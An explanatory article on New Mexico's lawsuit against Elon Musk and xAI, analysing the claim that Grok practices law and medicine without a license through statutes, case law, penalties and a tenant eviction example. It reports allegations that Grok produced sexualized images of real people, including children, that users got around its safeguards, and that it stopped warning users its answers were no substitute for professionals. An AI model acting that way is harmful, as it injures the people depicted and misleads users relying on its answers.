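# New Mexico's claim that Grok practiced law without a license

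## The lawsuit and the objection to it

On December 1, 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Elon Musk and five of his companies over the AI chatbot Grok. Most of the suit concerns sexual images that Grok allegedly made of real people in the state, including children. But one of its six claims is that Grok practices law and medicine without a license when it answers people's legal and medical questions.

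Unauthorized practice of law means doing work that a state reserves for licensed lawyers without holding a license. US states have long enforced rules against it, mostly against people, such as disbarred lawyers who keep taking clients or notaries who fill in immigration papers and also advise on them. Those rules are an awkward fit for a chatbot that answers millions of strangers, and the New Mexico claim drew an objection within two days. Dan Frieth, writing on December 3 for Reclaim The Net, a group that campaigns for free speech and privacy online, argued that the state's theory makes it a crime to answer someone's question about their own rights without a license.

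### The parties and the complaint

xAI develops Grok, a program that writes text and makes images in response to what people type. Stempel (2026) reported in *Baltimore sues Elon Musk’s xAI over Grok sexual ‘deepfakes’* that Elon Musk launched Grok in 2023 and distributes it through X, his social media platform. X and xAI are now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

Torrez heads the New Mexico Department of Justice and had already won a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that Fortune (2026) described as a $900 million case. In August he was reportedly working with state lawmakers on two bills about consumer protection and child safety online, with provisions covering AI and chatbots. The Grok suit instead relies on existing state law.

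New Mexico filed its complaint, whose allegations have not yet been proved, in the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe as case number D-101-CV-2026-03299. The complaint is 83 pages long, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026). The defendants are Elon Musk, X.AI Corp., X Corp., X Payments LLC, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. The state alleges that they all worked as a single integrated business to develop, distribute and make money from Grok, according to a Korean news report, *뉴멕시코주, 83쪽 소장으로 머스크·xAI 제소…그록 성적 이미지 책임 묻는다* (송, 2026). If the court accepts that, no company can avoid liability by arguing that another one built or sold the product.

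Most of the complaint is about images. The state alleges that Grok produced dozens of sexualized images of adult and underage New Mexicans without their consent, and that employees, testers and users had warned the companies that this would happen. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, that Grok made about three million sexualized images between December 29, 2025, and January 8, 2026, including about 23,000 of children. New Mexico had already joined other states in a January letter to xAI. The Michigan Attorney General (2026) listed four demands from that letter, all about images and none about legal or medical answers: that xAI stop Grok from producing the images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content.

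Faisal (2026), in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, lists the six claims:

- The companies violated the Unfair Practices Act, New Mexico's consumer-protection statute; among the state's allegations is that they presented Grok and X as safe while knowing of harmful exchanges involving minors.
- They engaged in unconscionable trade practices, which means, roughly, taking grossly unfair advantage of customers.
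- They unfairly collected and exploited children's data.
- They engaged in the unauthorized practice of law and medicine.
- They enriched themselves unjustly, so that they should have to give up the profits.
- They created a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large that a court can order the responsible party to clear up.

The state wants the court to permanently ban the alleged practices, impose a civil penalty of $5,000 for each willful violation of the Unfair Practices Act, make the companies surrender their profits from the conduct, and order steps against the nuisance. It has asked for a jury.

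### What the state alleges about law and medicine

The fourth claim got little attention in the first days. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), for example, covers the images, the training data and the penalties but not the licensing claim. In substance, the state makes three allegations and one request.

The lawsuit alleges that Grok's statements on legal and medical matters are themselves the practice of law and medicine. The rest of the claim depends on this allegation. State licensing laws cover the practice of a profession but not general discussion of its subject, since otherwise a newspaper columnist would need a license to write about divorce or high blood pressure. The state therefore has to show that Grok's statements count as practice. It also has to attribute that practice to a person or company, because a program cannot hold a license or be a defendant,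 and the defendants did not write Grok's answers themselves.

The state also alleges that Grok lacks the competence that legal work requires. Licensing addresses competence through the bar examination, which protects clients who cannot judge a lawyer's skill themselves. But the claim may not need this allegation, because rules against unlicensed practice do not ordinarily depend on the quality of the work, and someone without a license breaks them even by giving a client excellent advice. A licensed lawyer who gives terrible advice may be liable for malpractice, but not for unlicensed practice. Incompetence does matter for showing harm and for persuading a judge that the public needs protection from Grok in particular.

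According to the state, Grok has also largely stopped telling users that its answers are no substitute for a professional's. This helps the state argue that users now have less reason to doubt what they read. But if the missing warning is what makes the conduct unlawful, restoring it would be an adequate cure, and the state would have a weaker case for forbidding the answers themselves. If the answers are unlawful practice even with a warning, its removal seems relevant only as evidence of how the companies treat their users.

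New Mexico is asking for a permanent injunction, a court order that would forbid the unlicensed practice of law and medicine through Grok. A party that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court. The effect on Grok would depend on how the court defined practice. Under a narrow definition, Grok could still explain what a statute of limitations is, but a broad one might require it to refuse to help anyone who mentioned a lease.

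In the first days after the filing, no information was available on which Grok answers the state quotes as examples of practicing law, which statutes it cites for this claim, or how much money, if any, it seeks under the claim. The $5,000 figure comes from the Unfair Practices Act. If the state also treats each unlicensed answer as a violation of that act, the total would be far larger, because Grok has so many users. Whether it does so is a separate question from whether it can get an order to stop the practice.

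### Why the state sued under state law alone

The state disclaims all federal claims in its complaint to keep the case in state court in Santa Fe. A defendant sued in state court may move the case to federal court, a step called removal, if the plaintiff could have filed it there originally. Usually that requires either a claim that arises under federal law or a dispute between citizens of different states. Musk and his companies cannot use the second ground, wherever they are based, because a state does not count as a citizen of any state. The disclaimer is meant to prevent them from using the first.

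The disclaimer makes it harder for the companies to argue that some parts of the suit are federal claims labeled as state ones. Federal criminal law also covers child sexual abuse material, and the allegations about users under 13 and missing parental consent resemble the subject of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute that state attorneys general can enforce in federal court.

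The claim about law and medicine needs this protection least, because licensing professions is ordinarily left to the states. Federal law is more likely to come up as a defense. The companies could argue that Grok's answers are protected by the First Amendment or by Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. But even a strong federal defense does not normally make a case removable to federal court, because courts consider the plaintiff's claims, not the expected defenses. Exceptions include state-law claims that a court cannot decide without settling a substantial federal question, and the companies may try to invoke an exception. They have 30 days after being served to seek removal.

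New Mexico had prepared for the Section 230 defense before, in its case against Meta. In a briefing on that case, the New Mexico Department of Justice said it had deliberately sued Meta over the company's own conduct, not as a publisher of other people's posts. The same approach suits Grok's answers, perhaps even better, because no other user wrote them.

If the case stays in state court, a trial judge will be the first to rule on the free-speech objections and decide whether New Mexico may forbid a chatbot to give legal advice. The companies could take a First Amendment argument to the US Supreme Court, but generally only after going through New Mexico's appellate courts.

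### The companies' response

Bot Mutiny reported that as of December 3 there was no sign of an answer (the formal reply to a complaint) and no hearing date. Musk, xAI and SpaceX had not commented in the initial coverage. Their statements before the suit were about images. In January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes a statement that SpaceX's AI subsidiary issued on November 23, when Virginia and Oregon sued over the images under their own consumer-protection statutes. The company called such material abhorrent, said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and said those people should be prosecuted.

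The companies' defense, that users who got around the safeguards are to blame, does not carry over to legal advice. New Mexico disputes that description even for the images, alleging that the harm came from deliberate decisions about how to design and run Grok. A tenant who shows Grok an eviction notice and asks what to do is using a general question-answering product to answer a question, without getting around any safeguard. On the legal-advice claim, the companies will have to defend Grok's answer itself.

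The obvious objection is a free-speech argument, which xAI has already made in Minnesota. In July it sued the state's attorney general over a new law against "nudification" technology, software that makes fake nude images of real people. Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*, reported that xAI considers the law too broad and says it infringes on free speech. xAI filed that suit before the law took effect, whereas New Mexico has already begun an enforcement case. Federal courts generally decline to interrupt state enforcement cases, so the companies will probably have to raise any free-speech argument as defendants.

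### Reclaim The Net's objection

Frieth makes his charge about licensing only in the subheading of his article. The body discusses whether a company should be liable when people misuse its tool, whether the threat of liability leads to over-restriction, and what identity checks do to users. These questions bear mainly on the image and child-safety parts of the suit. For instance, the state faults Grok and X for having no effective age verification, but a service cannot easily confirm that someone is an adult without learning something about who that person is. The worry about over-restriction also applies to legal advice. A company under a permanent order not to practice law has a strong reason to make its chatbot refuse more than the order requires, because it could be held in contempt for a forbidden answer but loses little by refusing needlessly.

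Since the licensing charge gets no argument of its own, the reasoning behind it has to come from the charge itself. It runs from two premises to a conclusion:

1. On the state's theory, answering a question about a person's own rights is practicing law.
2. Doing that without a license is a crime.
3. So only licensed sources may answer.

The first premise is the broadest reading of the state's theory. Suppose one tenant asks Grok how many days' notice a landlord must give, and another pastes in the notice she received and asks whether to move out or fight it. Both are asking about their own rights. A court could hold that Grok practices law when it answers the second tenant and still allow it to answer the first. Whether Torrez is seeking that narrower ruling or the broad one depends on the wording of the claim and the examples behind it, which the early accounts leave out.

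As for the second premise, Frieth is right that New Mexico has a criminal statute on unlicensed practice, but this is a civil suit. The state is asking for an order and for money, and nobody faces jail in it. A weaker version of his worry remains, because if a civil court decides that answering such questions is the practice of law, a prosecutor could later use that definition in a criminal case, although a different judge would have to agree.

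The conclusion that Grok practiced law has the broadest implications. An injunction against Musk's companies would bind them and those acting together with them. It would not bind a law librarian, a tenants' union or another company's chatbot, and a trial court's ruling is not binding precedent for other courts. But other courts could still apply the ruling's reasoning, particularly if an appellate court adopts it. If Grok practices law simply by answering legal questions, so does a neighbor who explains how small claims court works. To avoid that result, the state has to identify a relevant difference between Grok and the neighbor. Incompetence does not distinguish them, because the neighbor may be less competent than Grok, and neither does the lack of a disclaimer, because neighbors rarely give one. A more promising distinction seems to be that the companies offer Grok's answers to the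 general public as a business, though that would also cover the publisher of a do-it-yourself divorce guide.

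## What New Mexico law forbids and how it punishes it

Whether Grok is in the same position as the helpful neighbor depends on New Mexico's rules about legal practice. These are spread across a short statute, a set of court rules and a few decisions, none of which fully defines practicing law. The legislature repealed the general crime of practicing law without a license in 2011, and Frieth's premise that unlicensed answering is a crime would have been stronger before then.

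### Section 36-2-27 and advice outside court

New Mexico's basic prohibition, section 36-2-27 of the state statutes, requires "a certificate of admission to the bar" to "practice law in a court of this state, except a magistrate court," or to "commence, conduct or defend an action or proceeding." Magistrate courts handle smaller civil claims and minor criminal cases. The territorial legislature passed the law in 1909, and the state last amended it in 1999. The current text is in NMOneSource's *Chapter 36 Attorneys*, the official annotated code.

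The next sentence forbids an unlicensed person to "advertise or display any matter or writing" that could make people think he is a lawyer, or to "hold himself out as an attorney or counselor at law," which means presenting himself as licensed. Violators are "deemed guilty of contempt of the court in which the violation occurred" and of the state supreme court. A final clause lets qualified people from outside New Mexico assist local lawyers in a case.

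On a literal reading, the section does not reach advice given outside court. A tenant who asks Grok at home how to respond to an eviction notice is not in a court, and if the landlord sues, she, not Grok, will defend the action. The ban on holding out applies everywhere, but it concerns how a person or company presents itself, not the content of an answer.

The state supreme court's Rule 24-101(A) is broader. Under it, "no person shall practice law in this state" without being an active member of the State Bar, except where the court's rules permit it. In the Supreme Court of New Mexico's unanimous decision in *Salas v. Guadalupe Credit Union* (2024), Justice Michael Vigil explained that the state constitution gives the court exclusive power to regulate legal practice, so section 36-2-27 is invalid to the extent that it contradicts the court's rules. A separate statute, in Counsel Stack's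 *New Mexico Statutes § 36-2-1*, also directs the court to "define and regulate the practice of law" by rule.

Advice outside court can therefore break the court's rule even if it does not violate the statute. This difference matters for penalties because the 2011 act that lets the attorney general seek them covers unauthorized practice "in violation of Section 36-2-27" and does not mention the rules. Musk's companies can argue that a chatbot's advice is not practice in a court and so falls outside the act.

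New Mexico's best reply comes from *Salas*. The Guadalupe Credit Union had used employees who were not lawyers to sue its members over unpaid debts in magistrate court, relying on the statute's exception for those courts. The supreme court, which had narrowed that exception in earlier cases, concluded that when the legislature wrote the 2011 act, it must have meant section 36-2-27 "as construed and limited by this Court's rules." If the rules help define a violation of the section, Rule 24-101(A) arguably extends the section to advice given anywhere in the state.

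But the credit union's employees were acting in a court, and the rules only took away an exception that would have protected them. To apply the statute to Grok, a judge would also have to disregard the words "in a court," and doing so would turn a ban on courtroom practice into a ban on practice everywhere. A judge might do that because the supreme court puts so much weight on protecting the public from unqualified practitioners. However, *Salas* did not require it, and courts tend to read penalty statutes narrowly.

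Torrez might get an injunction against the companies even if a judge decides that the penalties do not apply, because lawsuits over unauthorized practice predate the 2011 act. David Norvell, then attorney general, took a collection agency to court over it in the early 1970s, and in 1978 the state supreme court confirmed that the state bar could sue to prevent it.

### How the courts describe legal practice

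Although the supreme court has the power to define legal practice, it has repeatedly declined to write a general definition. In *State ex rel. Norvell v. Credit Bureau of Albuquerque* (1973) it gave as its reason "the infinite number of fact situations" that could come up, each of which a court has to judge on its own circumstances. It had taken the same position in 1967. What it offered in *Norvell* was a list of six signs of legal practice:

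1. representing parties before courts or administrative bodies
2. preparing pleadings and other papers for their cases
3. managing those cases
4. giving legal advice and counsel
5. providing a service that requires legal knowledge or skill
6. preparing documents and contracts that secure legal rights

Grok's answers could come under the fourth item, and a lease or court filing it drafts could come under the sixth or the second. The fifth is so broad that it would cover an accountant who works out what a client owes under the tax code. The court presumably did not mean that fitting a single item is always enough to count as practicing law.

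The credit bureau in *Norvell* asked businesses to hand over their claims against debtors, pursued those claims in magistrate court, often through a collection manager who was not a lawyer, and charged a fee that depended on the result. The case was not about advice either, and the court did not need the item about advice to rule against the bureau, so a later court could treat that item as a passing remark. But the Supreme Court of New Mexico quoted the whole list again in 2024, and a trial judge in Santa Fe is unlikely to ignore it.

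The court considered a situation closer to Grok's in *State Bar v. Guardian Abstract & Title Co.* (1978). Non-lawyer employees of title companies, which check who owns a property and handle the paperwork when ownership is transferred, were filling in the blanks on legal forms. The court allowed this if lawyers had drafted the form and filling it in took only common knowledge. It required a lawyer if the blanks affected substantial legal rights and protecting those rights took more legal skill than an average citizen has. It also held that charging separately for filling in forms counted as practicing law, because the companies would then be in the business of legal drafting as well as title work.

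The same decision, *Guardian Abstract*, also covers advice. According to the case notes that NMOneSource prints under section 36-2-27, title company employees practice law if they question the parties about their personal and property affairs beyond what the form requires, and then use the answers to advise them of their rights and what to do about them. This is probably the state's best authority on the content of Grok's answers. It supports treating Grok's answer as the practice of law when a tenant pastes in her eviction notice and asks whether to fight it, because she supplies facts about her own situation and wants to know what to do. It doesn't offer the same support when a tenant asks only how many days' notice a landlord must give, since she neither supplies such facts nor asks what to do.

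Grok differs from the title companies in two ways. The title company's employees sought out facts, while Grok's users often volunteer them. Filling in forms was also incidental to the companies' main business, which is partly why the court tolerated it, whereas answering questions is a general chatbot's main business. The second difference could count against xAI, because its answers are not a by-product of another service, or in its favor, if it charges nothing extra for legal answers.

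### Whether practice has to be a business

New Mexico's sources partly support the view that practicing law means doing legal work as a business. That requirement would protect a neighbor who explains small claims court, but it might not protect a company that answers legal questions commercially through a product like Grok. In *Norvell* the supreme court left room for a layperson to appear in magistrate court on a "casual and non-recurring basis," without soliciting clients or charging fees. A 1960 opinion by the state attorney general described practicing law as carrying on the business of a lawyer, usually for a livelihood or at least for gain, and said that it includes advice on matters that are not before a court.

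However, the requirement that practice be commercial has not held up for work in court. The state supreme court said in 2012 that its rule applies to every court in the state "without exception," so the leeway *Norvell* left now exists only where the rules provide for it. In 1997 the state's court of appeals held that a father who brought a medical malpractice claim for his minor son was practicing law without a license, although he was presumably not charging a fee. New Mexico's courts have not extended that strictness to informal, unpaid advice from a neighbor, and they would have good reason not to. But Torrez has no clear holding that practice must be commercial, so he will have to ask the court to add that limit if he wants a ruling that covers Grok but not the neighbor.

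### The definition that lawmakers did not adopt

Lawmakers tried several times to define the practice of law themselves. The Legislative Finance Committee's *Fiscal Impact Report* (2005), a staff analysis of one such bill, quotes the attorney general's office as saying that the existing statute "does not define" practicing law. Hector Balderas, the bill's sponsor and later Torrez's predecessor as attorney general, tried again the next year.

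The New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 752* (2006) would have defined practicing law as applying legal principles and judgment to another person's circumstances or objectives in a way that requires legal training. It listed what this included, beginning with "advice or counsel to another person as to that person's legal rights." It would also have kept the criminal penalty for anyone who willfully practiced without a license.

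Under that bill, Frieth's charge would have been almost literally true. The general definition covered only work that needs a trained person's skill, which might have protected someone who merely repeated the notice period for an eviction. It would have been less likely to protect someone who advised the tenant to fight. A court weighs *Norvell*'s six signs case by case, but the bill would have made advice on a person's rights legal practice by statute, even if no court was involved and no one paid.

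To make this broad definition workable, the bill included 18 exceptions, including ones for accountants, real estate agents, car dealers, lobbyists and mediators. Volunteer advocates were exempt only if a New Mexico lawyer supervised their work, and there was no specific exception for publishers, librarians, friends or software. The committee's analyst had already noted that many exceptions in the 2005 bill seemed to address the concerns of particular professional groups, and that there could be many equivalent cases nobody had dealt with. The Corrections Department feared that the 2005 definition would cover its staff when they warned people on probation what could get them sent back to prison. It also expected trouble for "jailhouse lawyers", prisoners who help other prisoners with their cases.

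House Bill 752, which would have replaced section 36-2-27 in 2006, did not become law. The section's official history shows no change after 1999. Another legislator's bill again proposed a statutory definition the following year, according to the Legislative Finance Committee's *Fiscal Impact Report* (2007), but it did not change the section either.

In 2011, the legislature adopted the 2006 bill's remedies almost word for word in *HB 413*, but it left out the bill's definition of legal practice and abolished the criminal penalty. The companies could argue that lawmakers considered making personal advice legal practice and chose not to. This is a modest argument, since bills fail for many reasons and the supreme court has final authority over the definition. Still, it makes it harder for the state to claim that the legislature meant to punish advice as such.

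### The civil penalties

The 2011 act lets both private people and public authorities sue. New Mexico can also use its consumer-protection statute, whose current text is in hopb.co's *New Mexico Unfair Practices Act*. The Supreme Court of New Mexico has its own procedure under its *Rules Governing the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2013).

| Provision | Who can use it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
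| Section 36-2-28.1 | Anyone who loses money or property | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater, plus restitution; up to three times the damages or $3,000, whichever is greater, if willful |
| Section 36-2-28.1 | Anyone likely to be damaged | Injunction |
| Section 36-2-28.2 | Attorney general, state bar or authorized local bar | Up to $5,000 per violation, injunction, restitution |
| Unfair Practices Act | Attorney general | Up to $5,000 per willful violation, injunction, restitution |
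| Unfair Practices Act | Anyone who loses money or property | Actual damages or $100, whichever is greater; up to three times the damages or $300, whichever is greater, if willful |
| Supreme court's rules | Disciplinary Board | $250 to $1,000 per incident, injunction, restitution, costs |

The state has to prove different things to get each of the two $5,000 penalties. Under section 36-2-28.2, it must show that the companies practiced law in violation of section 36-2-27, but not that they meant to or that they misled anyone. Under the Unfair Practices Act, it must show that they willfully engaged in an unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practice, but it does not have to establish what counts as practicing law.

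The deception theory requires proof under the act that a business knowingly made a false or misleading statement in connection with selling, renting out or lending goods or services, extending credit, or collecting debts. "Knowingly" includes cases where the business should have realized with reasonable diligence that the statement was misleading. If a user pays nothing for Grok, the companies could also argue that no sale was involved.

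If New Mexico seeks penalties under both section 36-2-28.2 and the Unfair Practices Act, the total depends on what counts as one violation, which neither penalty provision defines. Under either statute, the maximum penalty for a thousand answers would be $5 million if a judge counted each answer as a violation, or $5,000 if the judge treated the whole service as one continuing violation.

It is less clear whether the state could collect both penalties for the same answers. The supreme court held in *Salas* that the remedies in the two statutes are not exclusive, and let the credit union's members sue under both. But the court relied on clauses in the sections about private suits, and section 36-2-28.2 has no such clause.

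*Salas* also widened the group of people who can sue. The credit union's employees had taken the members to court, not represented them, but the supreme court ruled that anyone who loses money or property because of unauthorized practice may bring a claim, whoever received the legal service. If Grok's answers count as practicing law, a landlord could in principle sue xAI because Grok wrongly told his tenant to stop paying rent. He would have to prove that the advice caused his loss, which may be difficult if the tenant was short of money anyway.

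Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction even more easily, because they need only be "likely to be damaged" and do not have to prove any loss of money. When the bill was pending, the state courts' administrative office noted that this was a lower standard than the immediate and irreparable harm that court rules normally require. A successful plaintiff also recovers attorney fees, so small claims can be worth bringing. The law creates these significant powers without defining the conduct they apply to.

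Under the act, someone who aids or abets another's unauthorized practice can also owe up to $1,000 for the first violation and up to $5,000 for each later one. This may matter in a suit against several related companies. When the act was still a bill, the attorney general's office objected that it did not define aiding and abetting.

The office also raised a more basic objection, warning that the bill "significantly intrudes" on the supreme court's traditional role and could lead to a multiplicity of suits, according to the Legislative Finance Committee's *Fiscal Impact Report* (2011). Musk's lawyers could cite that warning against Torrez, who now runs the office. The argument would probably fail, since the supreme court allowed a suit under the same act to go ahead in 2024 without questioning the act's validity.

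The supreme court's procedure would avoid the objection. Under its 2013 rules, a lawyer for the Disciplinary Board investigates a complaint and can petition the supreme court for an injunction. A hearing officer takes the evidence, and the court then decides whether the conduct was the practice of law. The fines are much lower, but the ruling would come from the court with the power to define the practice of law for the whole state. In the Santa Fe suit, a trial judge will have to rely on *Norvell* and *Guardian Abstract*, and an appeal could take years to produce a supreme court ruling.

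### Whether unlicensed answering is a crime

New Mexico had a crime of this kind from 1925 until 2011. Section 36-2-28 allowed a fine of up to $500, up to six months in jail, or both for violating section 36-2-27. Someone prosecuted only for advice given outside court could have argued that section 36-2-27 covered only practice "in a court." The 2011 act repealed section 36-2-28, effective July 1 of that year. The state Senate passed the act 38 to 0, according to LegiScan's *NM HB413* (2011), and the governor signed it on April 6.

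Frieth's premise is therefore wrong as a general statement of New Mexico law. A person without a law license who answers a stranger's question about her lease may face a civil suit if a court regards the answer as legal practice, but the state's general statute on legal practice no longer makes it a criminal offense. Unlicensed practice can still lead to criminal punishment or jail in two narrower circumstances.

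One is contempt of court, which section 36-2-27 still provides for and which can lead to jail. The legislature's analysts noted in 2011 that the repeal left this power intact. The section makes violators guilty of contempt of the supreme court and of the "court in which the violation occurred." The second part doesn't fit a chatbot's advice well, because the advice isn't given in a court. In practice, contempt is more likely after someone has disobeyed an order. Under the 2013 rules, the court first forbids the conduct, and a person who continues can face fines or imprisonment. A 1917 case in the code's notes also involved an existing order, against a suspended lawyer who kept presenting himself as an attorney. If xAI lost the Grok case, it would risk this kind of contempt only by disobeying the injunction.

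The other law that could apply is a 1987 statute on immigration practice. It forbids providing "for compensation any service constituting the unlawful practice of law," according to Counsel Stack's *New Mexico Statutes § 36-3-5*. PocketLaw's *Immigration and Nationality Law Practice* lists a later section of the same statute under the heading "Violation is a misdemeanor." Lawmakers wrote the statute for immigration services, where unlicensed consultants have long taken money from people whom bad advice can hurt most. It doesn't cover a neighbor who helps for free, but it might cover a company that sells chatbot subscriptions if a court decided that answering a user's visa question is legal practice and that the subscription fee is payment for it.

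A broad civil ruling in the Grok case could still have criminal consequences, because the misdemeanor in the immigration statute depends on what counts as unlawful practice. Before 2011 the effect would have been much larger, because the general offense and the civil rule both rested on section 36-2-27. If a future legislature restored the general offense, prosecutors would work from whatever definition the courts had adopted by then. They would also need proof beyond a reasonable doubt and a law clear enough to give people fair warning. It would be hard to argue that the supreme court's case-by-case approach gives that warning.

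A civil suit is the more realistic worry for someone who gives free legal help. If the Santa Fe court, and later an appellate court, held that any answer about a person's own rights is legal practice, a volunteer at a tenants' union could face a claim for at least $1,000 plus attorney fees from anyone who lost money because of the advice. That would discourage people from helping, even though nobody could be jailed for it. A ruling limited to commercial services, or to advice about what a particular person should do, would carry much less of this risk.

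None of these provisions punishes a person for asking Grok a legal question. The supreme court held in 1984 that representing oneself is not practicing law, so a tenant may use Grok to draft her answer to an eviction suit and file it herself. If the advice costs her money, the 2011 act may give her a claim against the company behind Grok. But she has to be acting for herself. A manager who files a large company's court papers is practicing law without a license, whether or not Grok helped write them, because a corporation generally needs a lawyer to appear in court.

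The case notes under section 36-2-27 include no prosecution of anyone for giving advice alone. They cover the collection agency, the title companies, the father and the credit union, none of whom was a defendant in a criminal case. The notes include one criminal case, a drunk-driving trial in which an unlicensed person questioned a police officer for the prosecution, but the defendant was the driver. The notes are only limited evidence about the years when the general crime existed, because the code no longer prints notes on the repealed section and a conviction for such a minor offense would rarely have produced a published opinion.

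## Legal information, legal advice and software in between

New Mexico's courts have never defined legal practice in general, but they have had to decide what their own employees may tell the public. On the website of their HelpLine, a free phone service whose staff are not lawyers, the courts define legal information as general facts about the law, court procedures and forms. They define legal advice as applying the law to one person's situation, which includes telling her what to do, what her options mean for her case or what outcome to expect. HelpLine staff may share information with anyone, but according to the same page, New Mexico law prohibits unlicensed people from giving advice.

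The American Bar Association, the main national organization of US lawyers, drew a similar line in 2002, when it circulated a draft definition under which a person practices law by applying legal principles and judgment to someone else's circumstances or objectives. Balderas used nearly the same words in his failed House Bill 752. In 2003, after federal antitrust officials warned that the draft would shut out competitors who were not lawyers, the association gave up on a national definition and left the matter to the states.

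Both definitions depend on whether someone has applied the law to a person's facts. People with legal problems usually want this, and they can move from a general question to a personal one without noticing.

### A tenant's five questions

Suppose a tenant in Albuquerque pays $1,000 a month and misses a payment. On a Wednesday her landlord hands her a notice demanding $1,100, which is the rent plus a $100 late fee. She asks a chatbot five things:

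1. What notice does the law require for unpaid rent?
2. I got my notice on Wednesday. When is the last day I can pay?
3. Do I really owe the $100 late fee?
4. Should I pay, move out or fight this in court?
5. Write my answer to the court.

Under New Mexico Statutes' *Section 47-8-33* (2023), a landlord may end the lease if the tenant does not pay within three days after a written notice. If the tenant offers the full amount due within that time and in the manner the notice states, the landlord cannot sue for nonpayment. The rule was still in force in August 2026, when Masse, Dorato and Fleming (2026) explained the eviction process to state legislators in *Short Timelines and Rising Rents*. A 2025 bill would have raised the period to ten days, according to LegiPlex (2025), but the legislature postponed it indefinitely, as Open States' *Nonpayment Of Rent Notice Period* (2025) records.

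The third day after Wednesday is Saturday, and when the last day of the notice period falls on a weekend, the statute extends the period to the next day that is not a weekend or federal holiday. The tenant therefore has until Monday. Her landlord should not file before Tuesday, because the state's court of appeals held in *Cheng v. Rabey* that an owner must wait for the whole notice period to end before filing.

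She probably does not owe the whole late fee. New Mexico lowered its cap on late fees from 10 to 5 percent of the monthly rent in June 2025, so the most her landlord can charge is $50.

Deciding what she should do is harder. According to the official form, NMOneSource's *Three (3)-day notice of nonpayment of rent*, nobody can evict a tenant without a court order, so she doesn't have to move out yet. Offering $1,050 may be enough to block the suit if a judge agrees that the other $50 was never due. Paying $1,100 is safer, but then she has to get the $50 back. If she fights and loses, she may owe the landlord's attorney fees, and the sheriff can remove her three to seven days after the judgment. She may also get little time to explain herself, since Masse and colleagues report that trials over unpaid rent can take as little as 40 seconds.

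*Cheng* also shows how a sensible reading of the documents can go wrong. The tenant withheld $40 from his rent after checking his lease and finding no duty to pay for water. But months earlier the landlord had asked him to pay $10 a month for water, and he had agreed. The court ruled that the two had changed the lease by their conduct, so he owed the money. (The landlord's suit still failed, because he had filed it too early.) A chatbot that had only the lease could easily have told the tenant he was right.

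### What court staff may answer

The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rule 23-113*, which the court amended in 2024, sets out what court employees may tell people who have no lawyer. Employees may provide citations to statutes, dictionary definitions of legal terms, forms and general explanations of court procedure. They may not interpret or apply the law "based on specific facts," recommend whether to file a case, predict how it will end or tell anyone what to say in court.

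The tenant could get her first answer from the New Mexico Courts' self-help website, which explains the three-day notice. A court employee could not tell her whether she owes the late fee or whether to fight, since both answers would require applying the law to her case.

It is less clear whether a clerk may work out the tenant's deadline for her. The City of Artesia, in southeastern New Mexico, says in *Information Available From The Court Clerk* that its court staff provide guidance on how to compute deadlines. But under a strict reading of Rule 23-113, a clerk could explain how to count the days, and the tenant would then have to count them herself. That seems a little absurd, because the counting takes no legal skill.

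Court staff can give a tenant facing eviction some help with the court papers. New Mexico Courts' *Resource Guide* (2025) includes Form 4-907, an official form for answering an eviction petition, and Rule 23-113 allows court employees to fill out forms in a person's own words. Courts in all 33 counties have scribes who read a form aloud and write down the answers word for word, according to Cibola Citizen's *Free program Helps Self-Represented Litigants and Jurors Complete Court-Required Forms*. A tenant who tells a chatbot to write her answer wants it to choose the defenses and the words, which the rule prohibits court staff from doing.

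Torrez can't simply apply these limits to Grok, though, because the courts also impose them to keep staff from taking sides, which has nothing to do with licensing. The HelpLine's limits are stricter still. Its staff may not look up laws for callers or explain what a legal word means, according to New Mexico Courts' *NM Courts Helpline Flyer* (2026). Librarians look up laws for people every day, and nobody supposes that they are practicing law. So a chatbot doesn't necessarily practice law by answering a question that a clerk would have to refuse.

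### The book on avoiding probate

Courts first had to deal with legal help for a mass audience when it came in print. In 1965 Norman Dacey, an estate planner who was not a lawyer, put together *How to Avoid Probate!* Probate is the court procedure for settling a dead person's affairs. The book had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of forms for wills and trusts, with instructions for each, and sold roughly 600,000 copies. The New York County Lawyers' Association asked a court to punish Dacey for practicing law and to stop the sales. The court fined him $250 for contempt and issued an injunction against him, his publisher and the booksellers.

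A divided appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the order against the publisher and booksellers. In *New York Cnty. Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey*, Eager (1967) wrote for the majority that it was senseless to let a layman sell "particularized legal advice to the public on a wholesale basis" when he could not sell it to one client at a time. Eager considered it irrelevant that Dacey never met his readers, because Dacey had chosen the forms, told people how to complete them, and meant them to rely on his judgment.

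Justice Stevens dissented. He considered the essence of legal practice to be advising "a particular person in a particular situation," within a relationship of confidence and trust, whereas Dacey had offered general advice on common problems to anyone who bought the book. In his view, publishing did not become legal practice because a reader might treat a passage as the solution to her own problem. He added that there was no evidence the book had harmed anyone, and that the state had other laws against false advertising. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed the decision and adopted his dissent on December 29, 1967 (*New York Lawyers' Assn. v. Dacey*).

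Dacey had already lost a similar case in Connecticut, where he had met customers in person and prepared their wills and trusts while earning a 6 percent commission on the mutual fund shares he sold them. Stevens distinguished that case because Dacey had fitted the documents to individual customers. Under this approach, a publisher could sell the tenant a guide with the three-day rule, the cap on late fees and a sample answer to copy, but it could not send someone to her home to read the notice and tell her which defense to use.

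### Quicken Family Lawyer and the Texas exemption

Texas courts were much stricter about books. In 1992 an appeals court in Dallas held that a non-lawyer's manual on wills was the unauthorized practice of law, according to the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), an analysis for state legislators. The author had waived his free-speech argument, so the court did not consider it.

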